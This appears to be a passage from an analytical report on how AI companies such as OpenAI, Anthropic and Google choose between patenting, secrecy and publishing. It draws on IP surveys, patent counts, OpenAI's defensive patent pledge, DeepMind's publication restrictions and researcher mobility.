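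Only 1.4% of companies met that test, and they did 87% of the private research and development (R&D). Most of the others had nothing to patent, since only about 6% of all companies did any R&D. Most companies that did R&D had no patents either. The share with patents was 25% according to the paper's main text and about 18% according to its appendix. Hall, Helmers and colleagues found a similar pattern in UK data for 1998 to 2006, where 1.6% of registered firms patented, as did around 4% of those that did R&D.

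De Rassenfosse points out that the 87% figure means most research happens at companies that patent something, not that companies patent most inventions. Those companies may keep any number of their other inventions secret.

The survey also asked companies whether each form of legal protection was very important, somewhat important or not important to them. Across the whole economy, 14% of companies considered trade secrets at least somewhat important, and 5% said the same of ordinary patents. The table gives the results by industry.

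| Industry group | Trade secrets at least somewhat important | Patents at least somewhat important |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 63% | 53% |
| Information technology | 38% | 15% |
| Manufacturing | 31% | 13% |
| Retail | 15% | 5% |
| Other | 9% | 2% |

Information technology companies were about two and a half times as likely to value trade secrets as patents, and the ratio was nearly the same in manufacturing. Life sciences was the only sector where patents came close to trade secrets, as the Yale survey would suggest.

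The information technology figures are at best a rough guide to AI companies. The group includes software publishers and chip makers, but also telephone carriers and management consultants. A stand-alone AI laboratory might not be in it, because the code for scientific research services falls under life sciences.

Company size matters even more. Among companies with sales above $1 billion, 40% valued trade secrets and 34% valued patents, compared with 13% and 3% of companies with sales below $10 million. Since small companies vastly outnumber large ones, the 15% figure for information technology mostly describes small companies and probably understates how much a company like Google or Microsoft cares about patents. A company's age made no consistent difference. This suggests that a young AI company with billions in revenue would treat patents more like an old company of its size than like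 a typical start-up.

### Why patents and secrecy aren't simple substitutes

Mezzanotti and Simcoe found that companies that rated one form of protection higher tended to rate the others higher too. This held for every pair they compared, including patents and secrecy. If those two were simple substitutes, their ratings would move in opposite directions, because a company that relied heavily on one would have less use for the other. Mezzanotti and Simcoe conclude that companies don't specialize in one form of protection and can't easily swap one for another.

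Other surveys support a weaker version of this. In the Yale data, the effectiveness of patents had little connection with the effectiveness of secrecy. Hall and colleagues found that UK companies' ratings of secrecy and lead time are almost the same whether or not they patent. If patents replaced secrecy, companies that patent should have rated secrecy lower.

The positive correlation between patents and secrecy probably arises partly because some companies have more to protect. A drug company with a promising compound cares about patents, secrets and trademarks, while a restaurant chain may not care much about any of them. This difference would produce the correlation even if no company used patents and secrecy on the same project.

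The surveys also collected data on whole companies, while the legal choice between a patent and secrecy applies to each invention. Suppose a large AI company patents 8 of its 20 inventions and keeps 12 secret, while a small one patents one of its 2 and keeps the other secret. Each invention is either patented or kept secret, but the large company has more of both, so a survey would find that companies that use patents more also use secrecy more.

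This pattern would also appear if companies followed the simple model by patenting the visible screen feature and keeping the recipe behind it secret. The Census evidence therefore doesn't refute the trade-off for a single invention, but it does show that a large patent portfolio is not a sign that a company keeps little secret.

### What the surveys predict for AI companies

A training method is like the processes for which managers preferred secrecy, while a feature that chatbot users can see is more like a product. If AI companies behaved like the large manufacturers in the Carnegie Mellon and European surveys, they would seek patents on roughly 25% to 31% of their new training methods and 36% to 49% of their new product features.

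The order of those two ranges is more reliable than their exact values. Doubts about whether US courts will uphold machine learning patents could lower both, as could the speed at which methods become obsolete. The desire for bargaining power could raise both, especially at the largest companies.

Some AI inventions don't fit clearly into either products or processes. When a company releases a model's weights, rivals can take the model apart as they would a manufactured product, but how the company trained it stays private. Parts of a chatbot, such as the software that decides which of several models answers a question, can be as hidden as a process.

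The Yale researchers' explanation assumes that a company gains little by showing off its processes. That may not hold for safety methods, because the company with the refusal method may very much want customers and governments to know about it. But it can advertise the result without describing the method, so it still has an incentive to keep the method secret.

None of these surveys covers the companies now building the most capable AI models. Mezzanotti and Simcoe note in *Innovation and appropriability* that the Yale and Carnegie surveys focused on large manufacturers. The Yale sample also excluded companies without publicly traded securities, and its researchers warned that patents might matter more to start-ups, whose most marketable asset can be a patent. The Census data end in 2015, two years before Google researchers published the transformer architecture.

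The Census questions also left out lead time, which companies ranked at or near the top in the other surveys. The Census answers therefore show that companies value trade secrets above patents, but not how much either matters compared with being first. This is a serious gap for AI companies, since a lead of a few months over competitors may be worth more than any legal protection.

Results also differ between countries. When Cohen and other researchers compared large manufacturers in the United States and Japan, secrecy scored 51% for American product innovations and 26% for Japanese ones, while patents scored about the same in both. Hall and colleagues report that Cohen's team attributed the difference to the two patent systems of the time. American results may therefore be a poor guide to Chinese AI companies.

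All the ratings are self-reported, and researchers can check only some of them against behaviour. Mezzanotti and Simcoe found that companies that called patents very important were about five times as likely to have patented as those that called them unimportant, and obtained more than four times as many patents per dollar of R&D. Researchers can't check secrecy ratings this way because there is no register of secrets. In a survey of small Finnish companies that Hall and colleagues describe, 25% named patents as their most important protection and 15% named secrecy, yet 62% relied on secrecy and 16% patented.

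Survey results also depend on who responds. Most of these surveys went to research managers or didn't specify a respondent. When Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson surveyed companies' senior intellectual property lawyers in 2003, half named patents as their company's most valuable intellectual property and 12% named trade secrets. The lawyers also didn't think patents revealed too much to competitors. Hall and colleagues conclude that legal departments generally rate patents more highly than chief executives or research managers do. At an AI company, the same survey could produce quite different results depending on whether patent lawyers or the people who train the models answered it.

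## What AI companies have patented

Patents are public, so outsiders can check what AI companies patent without relying on surveys of managers. In July 2026, Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* reported 2025 counts of AI patent applications from IFI Claims, a patent data company. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had 27 in the United States, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had seven. The Chinese developer DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI had none. Samsung had 682 and Google 671.

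The table adds worldwide totals where IFI Claims' *Inventing AI* (2026), the report behind the story, gives them. Alibaba's figure comes from IFI's press release, *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026).

| Company | US applications, 2025 | Worldwide applications, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 682 | 2,162 |
| Google | 671 | 1,672 |
| Microsoft | 585 | not given |
| IBM | 460 | not given |
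| Nvidia | 401 | not given |
| OpenAI | 27 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 8 |
| Alibaba | 4 | not given |
| DeepSeek and xAI | 0 | 0 |

Part of the gap comes from what the companies sell. Samsung can use AI in its phones, televisions and chips. Only 23% of the AI patent applications that IFI counted worldwide concerned generative AI, which produces text, images or video.

### Applications filed or applications published

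The counts almost certainly cover applications published in 2025, whenever the companies filed them, although IFI and Axios both use the word "filed". Ordinary applications are published 18 months after their priority date, so those with a priority date after January 2025 were still confidential when IFI released its report on 28 July 2026. A count by filing date would have missed most of the year's new inventions and shown a steep fall, but IFI found 209,518 AI applications for 2025, more than the nearly 190,000 it had found over fourteen months for its previous report, *Tracking the evolution of AI with patents*.

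Anthropic's filings allow a more direct check. The patent analytics firm GreyB lists nine documents that Anthropic owns on AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks on a computer. All nine became public in 2025, but GreyB dates eight of them to 2024. The ninth is an international application from March 2025. IFI's figure of eight worldwide is close to the nine published in 2025 and far from the one dated to that year. IFI may have counted one fewer than GreyB because of the keywords and patent classes it uses to identify AI inventions.

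OpenAI's 27 are therefore applications that became public in 2025. The company probably filed most of them in 2023 and 2024, so they reveal little about what it filed in 2025.

According to IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026), DeepSeek held no patents or applications anywhere. But a year earlier, IFI had found one Chinese application from March 2024 that a DeepSeek subsidiary shared with several related companies. It covered a way of constructing a training dataset. IFI also found 26 more patents belonging to those companies, which a search for the name DeepSeek alone would miss.

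IFI found nothing for xAI, which fits Musk's stated views. He once told the television host Jay Leno that "patents are for the weak".

### Why the totals for OpenAI disagree

Published totals for OpenAI's portfolio range from 11 to 69. *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024), from the patent law firm MBHB, lists 11 granted US patents as of October 2024. IFI found 39 patents in spring 2025. Lumenci's *OpenAI Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025) gives 58 patent documents in 38 families, and PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) gives 69 families.

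| Source | Date | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBHB | October 2024 | 11 | Granted US patents |
| IFI Claims | May 2025 | 39 | Patents and applications |
| Lumenci | September 2025 | 58 | Patents and applications, in 38 families |
| IFI Claims | July 2026 | 35 | Applications that became public in 2025 |
| PatentVest | July 2026 | 69 | Single documents, though it calls them families |

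Some of the growth is real, and some comes from old applications reaching their publication date. PatentVest also lists US, European and international applications on the same code-writing method as three families, although by the usual definition they are one.

Acquisitions account for another part. PatentVest attributes 16 of the 69 to Rain, a chip start-up, and four to Rockset, a database company, and says that OpenAI acquired both in 2024. OpenAI filed the remaining 49 itself, none with a priority date before mid-2022. Lumenci reports only one acquired patent, although its list of OpenAI's most cited patents includes two from Rockset.

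The 49 home-grown documents have 40 different titles, some of which describe the same invention. PatentVest counts 34 to 36 distinct inventions across all 69 documents, but this can't be right, since the 20 acquired patents cover other inventions. OpenAI's public record up to mid-2026 therefore contains about 35 inventions of its own.

### What OpenAI's patents cover

According to PatentVest, OpenAI's strategy is to patent what competitors can observe and keep the rest secret. The Yale survey found the same split between products and processes among manufacturers in the 1980s.

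Most of OpenAI's portfolio fits the rule. It has patents or applications on Canvas, the pane where ChatGPT edits a document beside the conversation, and on letting a user circle part of an image and ask about it. Others cover the timeline for directing scenes in Sora, its video generator, and the way ChatGPT calls outside services. Another covers reusing computation on repeated text and, according to PatentVest, claims the automatic 50% discount customers receive on that text.

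By PatentVest's own descriptions, 11 of the 40 titles concern how to build or train a model, which contradicts its statement that OpenAI has no such patents.

OpenAI has a patent on Whisper, its speech recognition model. *Multi-task automatic speech recognition system* (2024), US patent 12,079,587, describes in some detail how to assemble the training data. OpenAI starts with recordings paired with transcripts and removes transcripts that a machine probably wrote, judging by signs such as missing commas or text entirely in capitals. It then uses a language detector to discard pairs in which the speech and the transcript are in different languages, unless the transcript is an English translation. It cuts the audio into short segments of equal length and trains one model to transcribe, translate and add timestamps. According to the patent, the dataset contains 680,000 hours of audio.

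Rivals could not have seen any of this by using Whisper, but they could read about it in a paper that OpenAI's researchers posted in December 2022, four months before the company filed for the patent. The patent incorporates that paper. OpenAI had also released the model and the code for running it.

OpenAI also published its text embedding method before applying for the patent, 12,073,299. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that a search engine can compare meanings instead of matching words. The method trains a model on pairs of related texts and on mismatched pairs, until related texts receive similar lists of numbers. Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues (2022) published it in *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* on 24 January 2022. According to Gillham's *OpenAI Patent List*, OpenAI applied for the patent on 23 January 2023, one day before the one-year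 US grace period ended. Publication had already ruled out a patent in Europe, which requires absolute novelty.

OpenAI was more careful with Sora. PatentVest found that four of OpenAI's video patents have a priority date of 14 February 2024, the day before the company announced the product. By filing first, OpenAI kept its patent rights abroad.

The rule would fit these cases if "what rivals can watch" included what OpenAI has already published. An application on fast web search, US 2025/0348482, is harder to fit. It describes distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A slow, elaborate system answers many questions, and OpenAI trains a small model on the answers so that it can respond quickly. A user would notice that the answers come fast but not how OpenAI trained the model. Another patent covers using distillation to teach a smaller model a large model's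 judgment about which personal details to remove from a text.

PatentVest's statement that OpenAI patents nothing on making models behave is also too strong. US patent application 2024/0362421 covers a safety-relevant method, a classifier that flags sexual, hateful and violent content and material about self-harm. The training procedure cleans the data and retrains the model repeatedly until the results settle, and it looks for cases where the model relies on a single loaded word. Outsiders can read in the application how the training works, but not how well OpenAI's current filter performs.

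A patent on a visible feature can still be hard to enforce. *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents*, a 2024 post on the intellectual property blog The IPKat, quotes a full claim from the patent on text editing. Most of its steps describe what a user sees, such as giving an instruction and getting a revised text. But the claim also requires further training of the model on data that draws on the model's own output. A rival infringes only if it carries out every step, and OpenAI can't see how a rival trains its models.

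PatentVest's findings about what OpenAI has not patented are more reliable. It found no patent on the training recipe for OpenAI's main language models, and none on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI published the feedback technique years ago, so nobody can now patent its basic form, and it has kept its recent training recipes secret. OpenAI may also have patent applications that outsiders can't see yet, because most applications with priority dates after early 2025 were still confidential when PatentVest looked, and OpenAI may have requested nonpublication for others.

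The record shows that OpenAI patents mostly products, plus some training methods that it had already published or that support a particular product. Nobody outside the company knows how many training methods it has, so the share it patents is unknown.

OpenAI also got its patents quickly, possibly by paying for faster examination. Gillham puts its average time from application to grant at 11 months, against an industry average of 24. It applied for one image-editing patent in August 2023 and received it in May 2024, less than nine months later. Applications are usually published 18 months after filing, so the fast grants made these inventions public much earlier. The IPKat argues that a company in such a hurry wants at least the ability to enforce its patents.

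### Anthropic's patents came from other companies

Anthropic has a small patent portfolio, nearly all of it acquired from other companies. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025) counted 61 documents in 18 families and classed 60 of the documents as acquired. PatentVest identifies the one patent Anthropic developed itself as US patent 12,387,036, which covers an agent that operates software by looking at the screen, and links it to the computer-use feature that Anthropic launched in October 2024. PatentVest concludes that Anthropic, like OpenAI, patents its products but not its science.

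Patent records list Anthropic as the owner of two closely related patents that appear to have originated at Adept: Zarkesh, Lukyantseva and colleagues' *Generation of agentic trajectories for training artificial intelligence agents* (2025) and Hawthorne, Kirazci and colleagues' *Magnitude invariant multimodal agent for efficient image-text interface automation* (2026). Both applications date from October 2024 and claim priority from the same eight provisional applications of March and April 2024. Five of those have "Adept" in their titles, and the first patent's description defines AI agents in a sentence that begins "Here at Adept, we define AI agents".

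Adept was a start-up that built agents for office software. According to *Amazon Onboards Adept*, Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and about two thirds of its staff, but took only a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Luan is one of the named inventors on the first patent.

The patent supposedly developed in-house almost certainly belongs to the same group. PatentVest gives its priority date as 20 March 2024, the date of the earliest Adept provisional applications. Patent Leaderboard's *Warut Vijitbenjaronk*, a page about one of the patent's inventors, lists several co-inventors who also appear on Hawthorne and colleagues' patent. Neither patent record shows how Anthropic came to own the inventions.

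These patents also cover more than visible features. Hawthorne and colleagues' claims cover how a model takes in a picture. The system cuts a screenshot into small patches and converts the colours in each patch into a string of ones and minus ones. It adds a marker at the end of each row, so the model can handle a picture of any shape, and feeds the result straight into the model. Zarkesh and colleagues' claims cover making training data by recording a person at work. Software intercepts each click, saves the screen as it was just before, and turns the click into a command that an agent can learn to issue.

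A rival couldn't learn either method by watching an agent at work, but it could have learned a good deal from Adept's public post about its image-reading model, Fuyu-8B. The post appeared in October 2023, five months before the first provisional applications. As with Whisper, the company filed after publishing but within the American grace period. None of this shows how Anthropic trains Claude to use a computer.

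The rest of Anthropic's portfolio is older than its work on Claude, and much of it is older than the company, which was founded in 2021. GreyB lists 30 of these documents, filed from 2017 to 2023. PatentVest reports that patent office records list IBM on the oldest of them. Several titles sound like safety research, including "Detecting Adversarial Attacks Through Decoy Training" and "Mitigating Statistical Bias In Artificial Intelligence Models".

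Counting patents by their present owner credits Anthropic with this work. GreyB counts this way, and it describes a peak of 12 filings in 2020, before Anthropic existed, as "a strong push in innovation" by the company. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Anthropic* page counts patents by who filed them and lists zero AI patents for Anthropic from 2014 to 2024. Both counts are defensible, but only the second measures Anthropic's own choices, and it suggests that the company almost never chose to patent.

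### Google and the other large filers

Google has often both published and patented a method. The best-known case is the transformer. Google filed a first application in May 2017, and its researchers posted their paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, in June. The resulting US patent, number 10,452,978, was issued in October 2019. Because Google filed before it published, it kept its patent rights in Europe and elsewhere, which OpenAI lost for its embeddings method.

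The 2019 patent claims a network with two parts, an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Most chatbots use only a decoder. Google's Noam Shazeer and colleagues applied for a separate patent on the decoder-only version. That application was published in October 2020, and Zarkesh and colleagues' patent cites it.

These patents didn't stop OpenAI, Anthropic and others from building their businesses on the transformer. Google got credit for the idea and kept a legal claim it could use later, at little cost for a company of its size. Azoulay and colleagues' comparison of AI patents to lottery tickets fits this case well.

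Google also patents methods that users can't observe. DeepMind's application on catastrophic forgetting covers a training procedure, and one of the pending Google applications that IFI singles out covers a system for routing requests between generative models. A company that files hundreds of AI applications a year doesn't have to be selective, and each patent adds to its bargaining position even if the company never enforces it.

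The other large American filers do much the same. Microsoft has applied for a patent on a simulator for fine-tuning models, and in April 2026 it received one on using agents to decide whether data is malicious. Nvidia filed the most patent applications on AI agents worldwide, with 225, just ahead of Google with 222 and Microsoft with 217. Nvidia concentrates on images and video.

Meta was missing from IFI's 2025 top ten. Telecom Live's *Google, Nvidia and IBM dominate generative AI-related patents, followed by Microsoft* attributes this to Meta's preference at the time for contributing to open-source AI. Patents let a company exclude others from using its inventions, which is less useful to a company that gives its models away.

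US counts are a poor guide to Chinese companies. Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026), which summarizes a WIPO report, notes that Chinese applicants typically file most of their patents at home. Huawei had 1,822 AI applications worldwide in IFI's count, more than Google. Alibaba's four US applications can't reflect how much AI research it does. In the previous year's ranking for generative AI, Chinese companies and universities held six of the top ten places worldwide, according to Axios' *Google dominates AI patent applications* (2025).

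Rankings also differ between organizations, each of which uses its own definition of generative AI. IFI ranks Google first for generative AI in 2025. WIPO's *Top Generative AI Patent Trends in 2025* ranks it seventh, behind the Japanese investment group SoftBank, Tencent, Ping An Insurance, Baidu, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and China's state electricity grid company. Neither list closely reflects who builds the most capable models, since an insurer and a grid operator rank above Microsoft in WIPO's list and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic makes the top ten.

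### OpenAI's promise to use patents defensively

OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025) says, "We pledge to only use our patents defensively." The pledge lapses for anyone who threatens or brings a claim against OpenAI, helps someone else to do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users".

The page is dated 4 February 2025, but MBHB had already quoted the pledge in October 2024, in an article that dismissed it as public relations. MBHB's main objection is to the last exception. Taking customers from OpenAI harms it, and criticizing it arguably does too. A rival whose chatbot gives bad answers to people who also use ChatGPT could be said to harm OpenAI's users. On that reading, OpenAI could sue almost any competitor and still claim to have kept the pledge.

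MBHB also doubts that the pledge binds OpenAI. A statement on a website isn't a contract, because nobody gave anything in return for it. OpenAI can rewrite or delete it, and a company that buys the patents would probably not be bound by it. MBHB adds that OpenAI gave up little, because it had few patents and kept its leading models as trade secrets.

These objections are strong, but the second goes a little too far. Under a doctrine called equitable estoppel, American courts can stop a patent owner from suing someone it misled into thinking it would not sue, if that person relied on this belief and would be harmed by the suit. No contract is required. A start-up that built a product around one of OpenAI's published methods could try this defence, but OpenAI could answer that, because of the harm exception, it never promised to leave a competitor alone. Courts have little experience with such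 promises. The first judgment to analyse one closely came from the UK High Court, in Moderna's dispute with Pfizer and BioNTech over its own patent pledge.

AI companies also have a reasonable case for holding patents defensively. OpenAI could stop others from patenting its methods by publishing them, but a paper would not help if Microsoft, Google or Samsung sued it over one of their thousands of patents. A company with its own patents can threaten to sue back, and the two sides often settle by licensing their patents to each other. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, large manufacturers gave bargaining power as a reason for patenting.

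The same logic would explain OpenAI's hurry, because a company can't sue or countersue over a pending application. It could also explain why Anthropic owns patents that IBM filed, since a young company can get old priority dates only by acquiring older patents. As of September 2025, Lumenci had found no lawsuits over either company's patents. That fits a defensive purpose, but most of OpenAI's patents were then less than two years old.

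The IPKat defends patenting on different grounds, arguing that it is more transparent than secrecy. The content classifier application provides that transparency regardless of the pledge, since any developer can already read how the cleaning and retraining works. But if the office grants the patent, a competitor that wants to use the same procedure in the United States will need a licence, or will have to trust that OpenAI doesn't regard competition as harm.

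## What AI companies publish and hold back, and how well secrets last

OpenAI's patents cover about 35 of its own inventions, and Anthropic has applied for almost no patents. Both companies had to choose between publishing and secrecy for nearly everything else they developed. In the late 2010s the leading AI laboratories published most of their important methods. By 2026 they kept the training recipes of their best models secret, though they still published much other research.

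### From open papers to internal review

Google's 2017 paper on the transformer described the design well enough for OpenAI to build its GPT models on it. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave the model's size (175 billion weights) and listed the sources of its training text and the proportion that came from each.

Google's DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find the best balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published in March 2022, showed that companies had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Any rival could then correct this in its next training run.

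OpenAI had made one early exception in February 2019, when it described its GPT-2 model in a paper but withheld the full version for nine months because it feared misuse. It had already written in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its usual publishing, and that sharing safety research would become more important.

OpenAI withheld far more when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* contains many test results and a long account of the model's risks, but no details about the model's size, training data, training method or the computing power used to train it. OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. Two months later, Google also withheld the size and architecture of its PaLM 2 model.

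OpenAI's two reasons for secrecy, safety and competition, would normally lead to different policies. A company worried about safety would hold back methods that could do harm and publish the rest, even if rivals benefited, while one worried about competition would hold back anything valuable. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason, although he expected safety to become more important. OpenAI could argue that any detail that helps others build powerful models adds to the risk. On that view, both reasons justify the same secrecy, and outsiders can't tell which one motivates it.

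In April 2025 the Financial Times, relying on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes the new rules as a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The rules particularly affected papers that could reveal commercially valuable techniques or expose weaknesses in products.

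A six-month delay is short compared with the 18 months for which a patent application normally stays confidential, but it still matters in a fast-moving field. If a method loses about 40% of its usefulness in a year, it loses more than a fifth in six months.

The scientists also said that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. If so, that is more serious than the embargo, because a delayed paper eventually appears, but suppressing unflattering results leads outsiders to think a company's models are better than they are.

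DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. That doesn't answer the specific claim. But the claim comes from unnamed scientists, who also said that DeepMind had held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A company that only wanted to look better than its rivals would have been glad to publish that research. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid trading public attacks with a competitor, or it may have become cautious about anything controversial.

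Like DeepMind, other AI companies became more secretive. By January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described companies withholding research that they might once have shared, and cited this as one of the things slowing the field.

### Why companies still publish

Publishing research gives something to a company's rivals, and the oldest explanation for why companies do it anyway is recruitment. Many scientists want to publish, both for their careers and because they care about contributing to science, and economists have found that some accept lower pay for the freedom to do it. On this account, a company's publication policy results from a bargain between managers who would prefer secrecy and researchers who want to publish.

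Companies also publish for reputation, because a paper shows customers, investors and governments that the company can do difficult research. They may also publish something because they want everyone to use it. Anthropic did this in 2024 with the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. OpenAI adopted it within months, so any tool that follows the standard can work with both companies' models.

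A company can also gain when outsiders build on its published work. *Bread Upon the Waters* (Shvadron, 2025) gives the example of two IBM researchers who discovered in 1986 that some materials become superconductors at unusually high temperatures. Sixteen IBM patents cite their paper, and another 563 IBM patents cite outside research that grew out of it. Shvadron estimates that the sixteen were worth $146 million to IBM and the 563 were worth $1.9 billion.

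To see whether this happens in general, he studied journal articles that 1,522 listed US companies published between 1990 and 2012. For each article he counted the follow-on research, meaning the outside papers that cited it, the papers that cited those, and the papers that cited those in turn. He also checked what the company and the article's authors did afterwards.

A simple comparison would be misleading because a promising discovery attracts both more citations and more investment from the company. Shvadron needed something that changed how much attention an article got without changing its quality, and he found it in how journals assemble their issues. Editorial staff usually group accepted articles in roughly the order they are ready, so some happen to appear beside the work of famous scientists. When journals were printed, more people came across those articles.

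He measured fame by the H-index, which is high for scientists who have written many frequently cited papers. For each article, he added together the two highest H-indexes among the other authors in the same issue, and compared articles only within the same journal and year. Articles in issues with more prominent authors attracted more follow-on research. The effect was stronger before the early 2000s, when researchers moved to reading online, and disappeared when he substituted authors from a randomly chosen issue. Both results fit the explanation that researchers found the articles by browsing.

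Doubling the follow-on research raised the chance that the company's authors published again from about 50% to 59%. It raised the chance that they filed a patent for the company at least five years later from about 30% to 37%. As a proxy for staff retention, Shvadron also checked whether the authors were still publishing ten or more years later. His estimate implies that a doubling raises the chance of this from 25% to about 33%.

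These effects are far larger than in a simple comparison, where a doubling adds only about half a percentage point to the chance of publishing again or staying. Shvadron offers several explanations. One is that his method captures the effect of extra citations from people who came across an article by chance, and these readers may be unusually likely to find new uses for it. Another is that companies may invest most in areas that academics avoid, which would make the simple comparison understate the effect. Either could be true, but the gap is large enough that the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

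The study's findings also may not apply well to today's AI companies. Its main sample leaves out conference papers, where AI researchers publish much of their work. The benefits of publishing were slow to arrive. When a company's patents cited outside research that built directly on its article, they did so an average of 8.2 years after the article appeared, and citations to later generations of research came later still. An AI company that expects a training method to be obsolete in three years would probably give little weight to such a slow benefit.

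The study also measures what companies gained when work they had already published attracted more attention. It doesn't compare publishing with secrecy, so it can't show that publishing was worth what the company gave away to rivals. Shvadron found that companies whose follow-on research was the basis for more patents by outsiders tended to produce fewer publications and patents themselves, though he warns that this is only a correlation.

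Some of his results do suggest which AI companies gain most from publishing. Companies benefited more from follow-on research when they held a patent related to the article, and when the field was new. Google is the clearest example, since it patented the transformer before publishing it.

### Whether secrecy drives researchers away

If researchers accept secrecy only reluctantly, DeepMind should have lost staff because of its stricter rules. In August 2026 the British data company Zeki published figures that seem to fit. According to Nolan, Zeki used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 it accounted for 49% of hiring for these jobs in Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share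 was only 18.6%.

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. Several facts suggest the rules did not cause much of the decline.

Of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% joined Anthropic and 14% joined OpenAI, neither of which publishes its training recipes. Anthropic hired 22 people for each one it lost in 2025. A researcher whose main complaint was secrecy would be unlikely to choose either company, though she might found a start-up or join a university.

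The current and former DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan also mentioned cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, the prospect of valuable shares at OpenAI and Anthropic, low morale and frustration at Google's position in the AI race. Fortune (2026) had reported earlier that month that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed two release dates and that its models were behind the best American ones. One former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research laboratory were suddenly asked to build products, a complaint more about the work itself than about publishing.

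The timing doesn't settle the matter either, because a comparison between 2023 and 2026 can't show whether the fall began before or after the rules of 2025. The ratio also tends to fall as a laboratory grows, since a larger staff produces more departures. And some DeepMind researchers must wait months before joining a rival, so a departure in 2026 may reflect a decision made in 2025. Zeki's figures are consistent with the recruitment argument, but they would probably look much the same if DeepMind had never changed its rules.

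### Published research on safety and on capabilities

A company can publish its safety research while keeping its capabilities research secret. Anthropic adopted roughly this policy in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), where it wrote that it generally doesn't publish research on capabilities because it doesn't want to speed up progress in them. The policy also suits Anthropic commercially.

Paper counts give only a rough picture of how the companies compare. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, or two to three a month for the three combined. It didn't count capabilities papers for comparison.

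In a wider count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI written at five leading AI companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They classed 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as research on safety and reliability. That figure combines companies and universities, so it isn't the share for any one company. They also found that the companies were concentrating more on aligning and testing models before release and paying less attention to problems after release, such as bias. Neither count extends into 2026.

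The categories are also less distinct than they sound. Delaney and colleagues included work on improving training from human feedback, which makes a model less likely to give harmful answers but also made chatbots useful enough to sell. The disguised requests in the refusal method would count as safety research, but a company might still want to keep the ratio secret because customers pay for a chatbot that refuses the right things.

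Counting papers doesn't show what they leave out. A company could publish 50 capabilities papers a year without disclosing how it trained its best model, and 50 safety papers without including the cases where its safeguards fail. If the reports about DeepMind's rules are right, its review made some of the most useful safety research harder to publish, because a paper that exposes a weakness in a product is often a safety paper. Companies also release safety information in system cards, the reports they issue with new models, and some do so partly because the law now requires it.

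### Researchers who change employers

Companies probably learn each other's secret methods most often by hiring someone who knows them. Suppose 50 people know a training recipe, 10% of them leave each year, 40% of those who leave join a rival, and one in five of those who join a rival passes on enough to reproduce the recipe. The expected rate is then 0.4 leaks a year, the same as for the training recipe in the simple model.

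People with the most valuable knowledge at the leading AI companies do change jobs. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a leader of Google's Gemini project and an inventor on its transformer patents, left for OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic within a day of Shazeer's departure. Google still owns its transformer patents, but Shazeer took what he had learned about training models with him.

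Some employers try to slow the spread of their secrets with non-compete clauses, which bar departing employees from working for a rival for a time. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reported that DeepMind made some senior researchers take up to a year of paid leave before they could start another job. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind employees contacted him every week looking for a way out. Google said its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively.

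Whether a company can enforce a non-compete depends on where its staff work. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, doesn't enforce non-competes, and in 2023 it extended its ban to agreements signed elsewhere. English courts enforce them if they are reasonable. TechRepublic reported that some of DeepMind's British researchers were considering a move to California to escape theirs.

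Putting departing researchers on leave for a year before they can join a competitor can be quite effective at protecting a training method, because much of what they know will be out of date by then. But it also makes the employer less attractive to join, and it can't help a company whose staff are in San Francisco, because California law voids most noncompete agreements.

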